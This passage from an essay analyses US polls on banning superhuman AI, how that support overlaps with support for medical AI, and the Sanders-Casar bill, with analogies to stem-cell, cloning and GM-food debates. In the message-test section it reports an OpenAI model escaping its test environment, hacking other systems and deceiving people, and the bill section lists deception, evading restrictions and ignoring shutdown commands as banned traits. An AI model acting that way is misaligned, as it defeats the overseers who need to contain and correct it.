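Experience with AI can also change people's views of it. *Public Perceptions of AI*, a 2025 survey by the polling firm Civiqs, reports that the most frequent users, a relatively small group, have highly positive opinions of the technology. In YouGov's 2023 poll, by contrast, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. People can like a chatbot and still fear more advanced AI, but these results make it unsafe to assume that everyone would favor a ban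 if they learned more.

### Steady unease and support for a particular law

The best evidence against dismissing public opinion altogether comes from questions about AI in general. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the data website Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared surveys from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. Each survey asked a different question, and all five found more Americans negative than positive about AI.

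Roser included only probability samples. To show why, he cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed. The AI Policy Institute and YouGov both used opt-in panels for the polls discussed here, so Roser's comparison of probability samples is a useful check that careless or insincere respondents didn't create the negative mood.

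Wording affected how many people took a side. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. People with strong feelings were mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

This mood predates the current debate. In a 2023 Monmouth University poll, 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm than good. AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* notes that a 2015 survey had similar results. But the mood has changed over time. In Pew's surveys, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes improved for two years and then worsened. According to Semafor, the share of adults who said AI does more harm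 than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year.

Skeptics who say the public has no real view of AI are wrong, because random answers would not lean the same way in five good surveys with five different questions. Zaller has conceded part of this point, writing later that his 1992 book about public opinion understated the force of opinions that political leaders can't easily shape and that people may struggle to express in surveys. Unease about AI could be an opinion of this kind.

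But none of the five questions named a policy. A person who is more concerned than excited might want a ban, a slower pace, safety tests, the right to sue AI companies or better job protection. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI. That finding also leaves open what the government should do. In *Preliminary survey results*, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023) found a broad consensus in the United States and Europe that AI needs careful management, but concluded that developers, policymakers and researchers still had to work out what kind of regulation would satisfy that consensus.

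In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 56% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, but this concern did not translate into steady support for a particular law. Their concern can hardly have changed much between questions, yet their support for a ban on more powerful AI depended heavily on the alternative. Support for federal oversight was much steadier, staying between 59% and 78% in eight versions of the question, which suggests that voters have a firmer preference for oversight than for a ban.

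The skeptics' argument is therefore strongest against precise claims, such as that 64% or 69% of Americans demand a particular prohibition, and much weaker against the claim that most Americans want more control over AI than they have now. A pollster could learn more by repeating Converse's method, asking the same people several months apart to choose between a ban, standards and no new rules. If most of those who chose a ban did so again, lawmakers would have better reason to treat their answers as a demand.

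## Whether the same people hold both views, and where they draw the line

Most pollsters publish support for a ban and support for AI in medicine separately, so readers can calculate the smallest and largest possible overlap between the two groups, but not the actual overlap. Even if people chose a ban twice, several months apart, their answers wouldn't show whether they also want AI in medicine.

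### How much the two majorities overlap

Suppose that a share *a* of adults would hold superhuman AI back and a share *b* want AI to have a role in medicine. As in the earlier example of two 60% majorities, the overlap is at least the amount by which the two shares together exceed 100%, and at most the smaller share:

a + b − 100% ≤ share holding both views ≤ the smaller of a and b

If *a* and *b* add up to less than 100%, the minimum is zero.

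In 2025, 64% of American adults wanted superhuman AI held back or never built, and 66% told Pew that AI should have a role in developing new medicines. These figures come from different samples, so they give only a range for the share who hold both views, from 30% to 64%. Sampling error in the two surveys could move the minimum by about three points in either direction.

If the two views were unrelated, about 42% of adults would hold both (64% of 66%). For a majority to hold both, more than 78% of the people who would hold superhuman AI back would also have to give AI a role in new medicines. Only 66% of all adults do, so people who are cautious about superhuman AI would have to be keener than average on AI in drug research. But only 18% of Pew's respondents said AI should have no role in new medicines, so at least 46% of adults would hold superhuman AI back without ruling AI out of drug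 research.

The Future of Life Institute survey asked the same 2,000 people about superhuman AI and about seven benefits of expert-level AI. Of these respondents, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, more than for any other benefit, and 8% called it a bad reason. Since 64% would hold superhuman AI back, between 47% and 64% of the sample held both views. At least 73% of those who would hold superhuman AI back therefore saw cures as a good reason to build expert-level AI.

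The same calculation works for other pairs of answers:

| View on building AI | View on medicine | Minimum overlap | Overlap if unrelated | Maximum overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold superhuman AI back (64%) | AI should have a role in new medicines (66%, Pew) | 30% | 42% | 64% |
| Hold superhuman AI back (64%) | Cures are a good reason to build expert-level AI (83%) | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Hold expert-level AI back (57%) | Cures are a good reason to build expert-level AI (83%) | 40% | 47% | 57% |
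| Hold superhuman AI back (64%) | Ending disease, aging and death is a good reason to build superhuman AI (58%) | 22% | 37% | 58% |
| Never build superhuman AI (30%) | Cures are a good reason to build expert-level AI (83%) | 13% | 25% | 30% |
| Never build superhuman AI (30%) | AI should have a role in new medicines (66%, Pew) | 0% | 20% | 30% |

"Hold back" includes people who want the technology never to be built. The last two rows are the relevant ones for a permanent ban like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill. At most 30% of adults in these surveys could have wanted both AI in medicine and superhuman AI never to be built, and the share could be zero based on the Pew figure alone.

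The overlap is clearest among people who scored high on the survey's quiz about what AI can already do. Of these, 91% called curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI and 72% would hold superhuman AI back, so at least 63% gave both answers. Among low scorers, the shares were 68% and 49%, so at least 17% gave both.

### Valuing cures without wanting the technology

People can call cures a good reason to build expert-level AI without wanting anyone to build it. In the survey, 64% of respondents said that AI systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop it. At least 47% must have accepted both reasons.

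When adults had to take a position, 17% wanted expert-level AI developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Even if all of them considered cures a good reason to build it, another 66% of adults did too but didn't choose to have it built under present conditions. Most people treated cures as a benefit to weigh against the risks.

The question about cures also didn't cover patients' own care. Someone might welcome a cancer drug found by AI and still refuse to be diagnosed by AI. In the same survey, 75% called access to education and health care regardless of location or income a good reason to develop expert-level AI, but some of them may have been thinking mainly of schools. The 47% minimum therefore applies to people who would hold superhuman AI back and see value in cures from expert-level AI. The share who would hold it back and want AI used in medicine could be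 smaller.

### Which kind of AI people expect cures from

Among the listed benefits of superhuman AI, 58% of respondents considered "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to build it, and 22% considered it a bad reason. That 58% is 25 points below the figure for curing diseases with expert-level AI, but the two promises are very different. Almost everyone wants cures, while some people have religious or practical objections to a world where nobody dies.

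Competing with other countries appeared on both lists of benefits, and 60% called it a good reason to build expert-level AI, compared with 59% for superhuman AI. So people don't seem to have rated a benefit lower just because superhuman AI would deliver it, and the mention of aging and death probably explains much of the 25-point difference. The high scorers reacted most strongly to that mention. Among them, 91% accepted curing diseases as a good reason, but only 55% accepted an end to disease, aging and death. Among all respondents, 67% called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to build superhuman AI, and those challenges presumably include medical ones.

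Respondents rated these benefits only for expert-level and superhuman AI, and didn't say whether they thought narrow AI could deliver the same cures. Pew didn't specify a kind of AI when it asked about new medicines. Two people could therefore give the same answers for very different reasons. One might expect narrow AI to find the cures anyway, and think patients would lose nothing under a ban on superhuman AI. The other might expect the best cures to come from superhuman AI, but be willing to wait until someone has shown that it is safe.

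The difference matters to anyone drafting a law. A ban based on level of ability, with no medical exemption, would suit the first person, because narrow AI would stay legal. The second person might be content to wait, or might want an exemption for the systems the ban is meant to stop. The published polls don't show how many people are in each group.

### Where respondents draw the line

After reading that expert-level AI could diagnose and treat patients as well as specialist doctors, 57% of respondents still wanted it held back. At least 40% of adults must have both valued its cures and wanted it held back.

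Most of these people probably did not want to rule out an AI doctor forever. Only 17% would never allow expert-level AI, and 17% of respondents didn't call cures a good reason to build it. Those could be the same people. If so, everyone who valued the cures would accept the technology eventually. Respondents may also have been reacting to the other examples, which included running multi-year business plans autonomously and writing software for critical infrastructure. An AI that matched specialist doctors but could do nothing else might have been more popular.

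Few people draw the line between expert-level and superhuman AI, which is roughly where it falls in the October 2025 statement. About 12% of adults would hold back superhuman AI but not expert-level AI, while about half would hold back both. Roughly 4% apparently wanted to hold back expert-level AI but not superhuman AI. That preference is hard to explain, so these answers probably reflect carelessness or confusion.

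A campaigner could reasonably reply that people who want both kinds of AI held back would still welcome a law against the more dangerous kind. But their caution about both makes a medical exemption harder to design. An exemption that let a company build an expert-level AI doctor before anyone had confirmed it was safe would go against what many of the ban's supporters said they wanted.

### Where the bill draws the line

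Lawmakers have started to write such lines into bills. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that proposed laws in both the United States and Britain would ban superintelligent AI.

The first summary from Sanders and Casar set a threshold that expert-level AI would meet, and also covered any system that someone could easily modify to meet it. Stan reports that under the bill they introduced later in September, a system must instead beat human performance in most domains or tasks to meet the threshold. Whether this includes expert-level AI depends on which humans it has to beat. An AI that equals specialists in most fields is better than an ordinary person in those fields, but it doesn't exceed the best human in any of them. The survey's definition of superhuman AI avoided this ambiguity by referring to the best human performance.

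Voters are unlikely to follow such distinctions. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes a superintelligence as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", or one capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A reader could take the first description to mean anything from a program that plays chess better than people to a machine that outperforms every scientist.

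The bill also bans systems well below superintelligence if they have what it calls a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason, this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including:

- the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers;
- the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
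- the ability to deceive humans;
- the ability to modify its own functions.

The last three come from Roll Call. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of these traits, even for use inside a company. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

The trait involving weapons could cause particular trouble for medicine. Software that designs drugs may also be able to design poisons, because both tasks require predicting how a molecule will affect the body. Read literally, the bill could therefore outlaw a narrow drug-design tool that isn't superintelligent. Regulators or courts might read it less strictly, since a program limited to chemistry is unlikely to lead to superintelligence. Until they did, a drug company using such a tool would be taking a legal risk.

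Reason's objection that the bill would outlaw current models depends on more than the trait involving AI research. The sponsors also said in their announcement that today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition, but its survey supports the objection too. The survey's quiz treated deceiving humans, another banned trait, as something AI can already do.

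Supporters of the bill can answer that a press release doesn't determine how a court would interpret a law, and that "automate" could mean doing the whole of AI research without people, which is a high standard. Under the sponsors' summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands. This suggests that a company might be able to keep a model after removing the trait that made it illegal, but it is unclear whether companies could reliably remove an ability to deceive or to help with AI research.

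Like that summary, Roll Call's account of the introduced bill mentions no exemption for medicine. Casar's remark about medical breakthroughs expresses a hope and wouldn't protect a hospital in court. After the pause, though, a developer with a federal charter could submit plans to the department for a large medical model that has none of the banned traits, then seek final approval before releasing it to the public. This process is closer to drug approval than to an exemption, and it may suit the many people who would accept expert-level AI once someone had confirmed its safety.

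Some people who worry about AI would also draw the line elsewhere. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus wants a federal AI agency and thinks a pause, even one lasting years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes the plan as first announced because it "clearly goes too far". The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

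In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Drug researchers and doctors could keep using general-purpose AI without an exemption if the bill banned only the activity. A ban on every model capable of it would face the same objection about today's models.

### The chatbots people already use for health

Any law that covered today's general-purpose models would directly affect many patients. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that a quarter of American adults use AI chatbots to diagnose symptoms. In the same June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Some wanted information quickly (28%), some liked that chatbots were cheap or free (22%), and some had questions they were uncomfortable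 talking about (18%). Chatbots also helped 15% decide whether to see a doctor.

Nearly all of these users found the information at least somewhat helpful, and 47% found it extremely or very helpful. They might well object to losing it, even if they said in a poll that nobody should build superhuman AI.

Most people say they prefer medical AI in which a doctor has the final say, but these patients type symptoms into a chatbot at home, with no doctor checking the answer. An exemption for AI that hospitals use under medical supervision would not cover them. To protect this use, a law would have to exempt the chatbot itself, which would also exempt much of what the ban was meant to stop.

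An exemption for "health care" could also cover uses that people dislike, such as chatbots for depression or loneliness. Among all adults, 36% thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, and 17% thought they do more to help. For loneliness, the figures were 39% and 19%. Most of the rest were unsure or saw no effect.

The survey is also one of the few to measure both concern about AI and use of chatbots for health in the same people. Among adults who were more concerned than excited about AI, 21% used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited. In another Pew result from 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned, so probably about 11% of all adults were both more concerned and using chatbots for health. They would make up about a third of the people who use chatbots for health.

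Kikuchi and colleagues also found that Asian Americans, adults under 50, college graduates and people with high incomes were more likely than other adults to use chatbots for health.

Concern about AI is not the same as support for a ban, but the gap between 21% and 60% suggests that people who want superhuman AI stopped may be less willing to use AI for health. If so, the share of people who hold both views could be below the 42% expected if the views were unrelated. The quiz results suggest the opposite, because people who knew more about AI were more likely both to value cures and to want superhuman AI held back.

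In the Future of Life Institute survey, about 47% of all adults both had used AI tools and would hold superhuman AI back. Many people clearly see no contradiction between using today's AI and wanting a much stronger kind held back.

### How a poll could measure support for an exemption

The Future of Life Institute survey asked about cures and about halting AI, but its published results don't show how many people gave each combination of answers. It also didn't offer a ban with a medical exemption, and neither did the AI Policy Institute's question about banning more powerful AI.

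The first step would be to ask every respondent whether the law should prohibit superhuman AI and whether it should allow AI in drug research, diagnosis and treatment. Half would get the medical questions first, in case thinking about cures changed their view of a ban. Publishing every combination of answers would replace the range of 30% to 64% with a single figure.

The pollster would then randomly divide the sample into three groups and ask each to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on superhuman AI. The description of the ban would differ:

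1. The first group would read nothing about medicine.
2. The second would read that the ban exempts AI for medical research and care.
3. The third would read that the ban has no exemptions, even for medicine.

The third group is necessary because some people may assume that any sensible ban exempts medicine. With only the first two groups, identical answers could mean either that people didn't care about the exemption or that they had already assumed it. If they had assumed it, support would be lower in the third group.

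The survey would need to be larger than most of the existing polls. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups, at the usual 95% confidence level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/d²

people, where *p* is the level of support. With support near one half, a 10-point difference requires 392 people per group and a 5-point difference requires 1,568. Weighting like that in the Annenberg poll would raise these numbers to about 650 and 2,600, so detecting a 5-point effect across three groups would take nearly 8,000 respondents.

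A pollster could use a final set of questions to find where people draw the line. Each respondent would read short descriptions of several AI systems and say whether the law should allow each one. The pollster would randomly vary what the system does (medicine or something else), how many kinds of task it can do, how it compares with the best human experts and whether a person has to approve its decisions.

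If people allowed medical systems more often than other systems of the same ability, they would be making an exception for medicine. If they allowed narrow systems but rejected superhuman ones for any purpose, a limit on ability would match their views without a medical exemption. Lawmakers would have the most difficulty if the public wanted to keep general-purpose chatbots for health questions but ban the same models for other work, because a company can't easily release a model for one purpose and prevent people from using it for another.

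## Whether the split would survive a public dispute over lost cures

Even a large, well-designed survey would measure opinion before anyone had campaigned on the issue. If Congress came close to banning superhuman AI, opponents would tell voters that the ban would delay cures and that patients would die waiting. They might show a patient with a particular disease and ask why the law would forbid the one model that could help. No pollster seems to have tested that message. The closest evidence comes from polls that mention a different drawback of restricting AI, and from older disputes over technologies with one use the public accepted and another it rejected.

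### Questions that name a price

American voters usually choose safety when a pollster tells them what they might have to give up for it. When Quinnipiac asked about safety standards that might slow AI, 86% chose safety. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 69% preferred to focus on safety review and 19% on AI's opportunities. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a similar Fox News result from May, when 80% of registered voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

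Support was lower when the tradeoff was more specific. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* reports a March 2026 poll on which of two goals the government should put first. In that poll, 58% chose helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits. Another 20% chose incentives to help America outcompete the world, even if companies profit while eliminating jobs, and 22% were not sure.

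Opponents of regulation most often warn that it would hurt the United States in its competition with China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. In a survey by the same firm a year earlier, most voters preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive, though a majority also wanted to keep America's lead.

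America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. Mentioning the threat of China becoming the world leader weakened that support, but even then only a minority favored rapid development.

Innovation, profits and national leadership are abstract compared with a sick relative. The closest evidence about health is the Health Foundation's finding that most British people would wait for proof that medical AI works. But that caution protects the same patients who have to wait. A ban on superhuman AI would make patients wait for a treatment to protect everyone from a different danger, and people might find that much harder to accept.

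### Message tests

The research firm Engagious tested a message about medical gains in two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Participants turned a dial to show their reaction from moment to moment as they listened to a script in favor of safety rules and an opposing "techno-optimistic" script, which promised rapid gains in health and longevity, food production and the economy. They did not believe many of the techno-optimistic claims.

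The firm wanted a message that would sell safety rules, so it had little reason to write the strongest case against them. It published no percentages, and it tested regulation rather than a ban. Its results suggest that vague promises of miracles would fail, but a real campaign would probably feature a specific drug and the people waiting for it.

The other half of the experiment shows how much a concrete case can matter. In the first round, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and risks that the first groups had dismissed as fearmongering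 now seemed plausible to them. Opponents of a ban could expect a similar effect from the story of a real patient whose treatment the law had blocked.

They would also start with the use of AI that the public is most hopeful about. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effect on seven areas, and medical research was the only one where a majority (57%) expected a positive impact. The next highest share of the areas it lists was 24%, for government effectiveness.

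AI companies would have trouble using lost cures to argue against a ban. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71% of adults thought AI companies were trying to encourage scientific and medical advances, but 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power, so at least 49% believed both. These people might accept that the cures are real and still distrust a company that cites them to oppose a law.

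### Surveys that present both sides

The University of Maryland's surveys are the closest thing to a campaign, because respondents read opposing arguments before they answer. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the university's Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels in summer 2025. Respondents began with a briefing, which mentioned that many people expect AI to create life-saving drugs and detect tumors earlier than doctors can. They then read a proposal to require AI programs to pass tests before being used for important decisions, including those in health care. After that, they rated ten arguments, alternately for and against, and said whether they favored the proposal.

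One opposing argument was that so much caution would hurt innovation and "we could lose out on many possible benefits of AI", which is close to a warning about lost cures. Although 60% found this convincing, 79% then favored the tests and 20% opposed them. So at least 39% of respondents, or about two-thirds of those who found the argument convincing, still favored the tests.

Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each argument for testing convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for each argument against it. People also felt more strongly about the arguments for testing. The first of these was very convincing to 39% of respondents, while only 20% said the same of the opposing warning about lost benefits. The most successful opposing argument, which 69% found convincing, was that federal officials could build their own bias into the tests. Opponents of a ban might therefore persuade more people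 by criticizing the regulator than by warning about lost cures.

The survey also included a proposed treaty that would ban weapons that fire without a human order, but would let countries use AI to find targets if a human gave the order. Respondents read an argument that the treaty would lead to more deaths, because AI weapons would likely reduce civilian casualties and would keep soldiers off the battlefield, and that countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage. Again 60% found the argument convincing, and 74% favored working toward the treaty.

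That is the best sign in any of these polls that support for a ban can survive the claim that the banned technology would save lives. The comparison with medicine is loose, because many Americans expect to be patients and most don't expect to be on a battlefield. The treaty's supporters could also reply that their ban would save civilians. Supporters of a ban on superhuman AI would likewise argue that it would save lives, but the danger they cite is more speculative.

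The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares its 2025 results with those of a similar survey in March 2024. Support for testing barely changed, from 81% to 79%, but support for the weapons treaty fell from 81% to 74%. Respondents read arguments in both years, so the arguments alone don't explain the drop.

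The 2025 questionnaire has no question about support before the arguments, so it can't show how many minds the arguments changed. The Program for Public Consultation's 2026 surveys in competitive states and congressional districts offer only a rough comparison. Their AI questions, published in *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), simply asked people to favor or oppose each proposal. *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that all the proposals, including one to regulate large-scale AI programs, had two-thirds support in both parties in nearly all of these places.

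Support for regulating AI was therefore high with and without arguments. But according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), the researchers picked these questions because the policies had already won support from both parties among people who had read arguments. They would have excluded any policy that lost its majority once people heard the other side. The Maryland method would work well for measuring support for a ban on superhuman AI, particularly if half the respondents gave their view before reading anything.

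### How much voters care about AI

Public opinion would be easier to change if people had little interest in AI, especially where their survey answers didn't reflect real opinions. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in Blue Rose Research's polling, published in 2026, although it had risen more than any other issue in a year. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue.

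Polls from the November 2026 midterms seem to disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%, in a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal. But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. The NBC and CBS figures may come from the same interviews, since American networks have usually shared an exit poll.

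Both results can be right. When voters have to name what mattered most, most of them choose the economy or one of a few other subjects. In the Associated Press poll covered by PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. When a pollster asks whether a particular subject was a major factor, voters can say yes to it and to many others.

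Mills reports that the side opposing data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) adds that Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms.

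It is much harder to tell whether AI cost any member of Congress a seat. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 supporters of rapid AI adoption among the 15 House Republicans known by then to have lost. That count means little without knowing what share of the winning Republicans also supported rapid adoption. Gage reports that the main network of pro-industry political committees lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, and that two groups attacking industry-friendly candidates beat all their targets. But most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

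None of these votes was about superhuman AI or medicine, and people could vote against a local data center without giving up any AI service. The midterms show that anger at the AI industry can influence some votes, but not that voters would still support a ban if opponents argued that it would mean losing cures.

AI and drug companies would probably be the ones to pay for advertisements about lost cures, and their unpopularity could weaken the appeal. According to Mills, when respondents to the Cygnal poll said which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

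A crisis could also suddenly make AI matter much more to voters. Pollsters interviewed in The Argument compared the issue to abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, polls showed that ending it was unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer once it happened. A serious AI accident might similarly mobilize voters for a ban, while a ban that took away medical tools people already used might mobilize them against it.

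### Cloning and embryonic stem cells

Americans had a similar argument over human embryonic stem cells, which scientists first isolated in 1998. These cells can turn into any tissue in the body, and researchers hoped to use them to treat diabetes, Parkinson's disease and spinal injuries, but obtaining them destroyed the embryo. Cloning raised a related problem because researchers could make a cloned embryo as a source of cells, but somebody could also place one in a womb to try to produce a baby.

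In a 2004 review of American polls for *Public Opinion Quarterly*, the communication researcher Matthew Nisbet found that few people knew much about either subject and that support depended heavily on wording. Two polls from June 2001 show the effect of wording. ABC News and the website Beliefnet described stem-cell research as using spare embryos from fertility clinics, and gave the hope of treatments as an argument for it and the objection to using embryos as an argument against. They found 58% in favor and 30% opposed. Pollsters working for the Catholic bishops told people that researchers would destroy "live embryos" in experiments and asked about paying for this with their federal taxes. They found 24% in favor and 70% opposed.

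The second question differed in several ways, so the word "embryos" can't account for the whole 34-point gap. Mentioning taxes and leaving out the cures must have mattered too. Gallup's results the next month help explain why wording had such a large effect, since 57% said they didn't know enough to say whether the government should fund the research.

The split was even clearer on cloning. In November 2001, Gallup found that 54% of Americans approved of cloning to aid medical research that might find treatments, while 41% disapproved. Only 9% approved of cloning to produce a baby, and 88% disapproved. Support for medical cloning was much less firm than opposition to cloning babies. When Gallup asked in May 2002 about cloning "human embryos" for medical research, 34% were in favor and 61% opposed.

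The split nevertheless lasted for years while presidents, churches and patients' groups argued about embryonic stem-cell research. In Gallup's annual questions on morality, acceptance of this medical research grew from 52% in 2002 to 64% in 2007, while acceptance of cloning humans rose only from 7% to 11%.

Congress still failed to pass a law reflecting the split. In July 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 to ban all human cloning, including for research. Senators who wanted to protect research proposed a ban only on cloning babies, and neither version became law. Nearly nine in ten Americans wanted cloned babies prohibited, but lawmakers would not compromise on whether to ban cloning for research too. A ban on superhuman AI could fail in the same way if some supporters rejected a medical exemption and others would not vote for a ban without one.

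The debate over stem cells and cloning differs from the one over AI in two ways. Opponents of stem-cell research objected to the medical use because it destroyed embryos, so reminders of how the research worked weakened support for it. Few people have moral objections to curing diseases with AI, and a hostile campaign would attack the ban on superhuman AI instead. Cloning also gave the law a natural place to draw the line. Producing a baby from a cloned embryo requires placing it in a womb, a visible act that a law can forbid regardless of what happens in the laboratory beforehand.

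### Genetic engineering in Europe

Europeans distinguished between uses of genetic engineering for longer. The European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys have asked about biotechnology since 1991. George Gaskell and colleagues analyzed the 1996 survey for *Nature* and found that people were more favorable to genetic tests and to medicines made with modified organisms than to modified food. People seemed to consider usefulness first, and would tolerate some risk from an application they thought useful. But they tended to reject applications they had moral doubts about, even useful ones.

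The first large shipments of modified soybeans reached Europe that year, and support for modified food then fell. The European Union approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004. In the 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 23% agreed that governments should encourage modified food and 61% disagreed. In the same survey, 64% approved of gene therapy and 63% approved of research with embryonic stem cells, although many of them approved only under strict laws.

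The split had therefore survived for at least 14 years, through a long public campaign against modified food. Companies that sold modified seeds often pointed to the technology's medical record, but this did not win public support for modified food. If the same happened with AI, people could go on welcoming drugs found by AI while rejecting superhuman systems, however often the industry mentioned the drugs.

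European shoppers gave up very little for their position, though. They could buy other food, usually at about the same price, and diabetics went on injecting insulin made by modified bacteria. Insulin and maize are separate products, so a government can license one and refuse the other, and a factory that makes insulin cannot be used to grow maize.

The most serious failure in the comparison with AI is that a single general-purpose system may both design drugs and carry out AI research. The split could last for a long time if the cures came from narrow AI, because voters would again see two separate products. If the best cures came from the same system that the law was meant to stop, voters would have to decide whether they cared more about the ban or the cures. Europeans never had to make that decision, so the European surveys can't predict what voters would choose.

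### What campaigns do to early leads

Votes on ballot measures show what happens to apparently firm opinions after months of advertising. In his 1984 book *Direct Legislation*, the political scientist David Magleby wrote that campaigns changed few votes on measures about which voters already had settled opinions, but that an early majority for an unfamiliar measure could easily turn into a defeat. Voters who become unsure tend to vote no, because that keeps things as they are.

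Campaign spending also matters. Early studies mostly found that spending against a ballot measure worked better than spending for it. John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser disputed this in 2011, finding that spending by either side affects the result.

Polling on genetically modified food offers an example. In 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on food made with genetic engineering. The University of Southern California and the *Los Angeles Times* polled voters that September and October. Washington State voted on a similar measure the next year, and the local Elway Poll also surveyed voters twice.

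| Measure | September (yes / no) | October (yes / no) | Vote (yes / no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2012 | 61% / 25% | 44% / 42% | 49% / 51% |
| Washington, 2013 | 66% / 21% | 46% / 42% | 49% / 51% |

Support for the California measure fell about 12 points between September and the vote. Opposition rose about 26 points, as the no side also won over most undecided voters. Food and seed companies had spent roughly $45 million against the measure, about five times what its supporters spent.

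In their advertisements, opponents argued that the measure would raise grocery bills, and rarely that labels were a bad idea in principle. They also made fun of its exemptions. Soy milk might need a label while cow's milk did not, and food might need one in a store but not in a restaurant. Opponents of a ban on superhuman AI could attack a medical exemption in a similar way, by asking why a hospital may use a model that a university may not, or why a company can build a dangerous system as long as it promises to look for drugs.

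Polls have put support for halting or banning superhuman AI between 58% and 69%. If support fell by 12 points, as it did for food labels in California, it would be between 46% and 57%. This is an illustration and not a forecast, because food labels involve a modest benefit and a modest cost, while supporters of an AI ban would warn of human extinction and opponents would warn of needless deaths.

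Supporters of restrictions on AI might not be outspent, either. Gage puts spending by AI-focused political committees in the 2026 elections at $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for safety groups and the industry's populist critics. A national ban would also have to pass Congress rather than a referendum, so advertisements would affect it indirectly, by influencing what members of Congress expect voters to remember.

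Promises of cures have done well on the ballot, at least when the campaign was well funded. In 2004, Californians voted on Proposition 71, a proposal to borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research. It excluded funding for cloning babies, so voters could support the medical research without supporting that use, much as people can support medical AI but oppose superhuman AI. Supporters heavily outspent opponents and featured many patients in their campaign, and 59% voted yes.

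A 2006 campaign in Missouri was closer to the argument that an AI ban would face. Voters considered a constitutional amendment that prohibited cloning a human being and protected any stem-cell research that federal law allowed. Early polls showed it far ahead. Opponents then argued that the cloning ban was a trick, because it defined cloning as placing a cloned embryo in a womb and so allowed scientists to make cloned embryos for research. The amendment passed with 51% of the vote, although its supporters had spent about $30 million.

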